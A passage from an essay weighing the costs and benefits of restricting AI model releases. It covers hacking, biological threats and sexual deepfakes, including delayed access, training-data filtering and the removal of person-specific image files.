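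### Hacking, biology and images

The balance isn't the same for every kind of harm, partly because a few months of delay are more useful against some than others.

In hacking, defenders can use the same model as attackers, and a repaired flaw stays repaired. This favours giving defenders wide early access before releasing the model to everyone. The delay needs to be much longer than two weeks, and its length depends on how quickly maintainers can fix the flaws the model finds. Permanent restriction makes less sense while open models are only four to seven months behind, because once they catch up, the restriction mostly affects honest users.

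Biological threats can't be fixed with a software update, and defences such as vaccines take a long time to develop and distribute. The harm is also concentrated in very rare events. A 1 in 10,000 chance each month of a disaster causing 100,000 units of harm averages 10 units a month, the same as the steady harm in the earlier example, but even a decade without a disaster would reveal almost nothing about the risk. Lambert's kind of evidence therefore doesn't help here, and it matters more that nobody can undo a release.

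How long a restriction would last in biology is also unknown. AISI warns against applying its figure of four to seven months to anything besides hacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 more forthcoming than American models about sensitive biology, but it measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. However, a restriction on dangerous biological knowledge would hurt fairly few people, most of whom work in institutions that a provider could vet. A developer can also filter that knowledge out of the training data and still publish the model, which keeps most of the benefits of openness.

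Withholding the next capable image model would prevent few sexual deepfakes, because such models have been public since 2022 and nearly every misuser already has a substitute. The estimate of added risk also depends heavily on what a new model is compared with. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged that open models added considerable risk compared with earlier photo-editing tools, but a new model might add almost none compared with last year's open models.

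Restrictions on the files that add a particular person to an image model are easier to justify. A file that makes a model produce sexual images of one real woman offers the public no benefit, and she can't patch anything to protect herself. Removing the file from a popular site won't delete the copies people already have, but it stops others from finding it there, and people can keep using the general image model it was built on.
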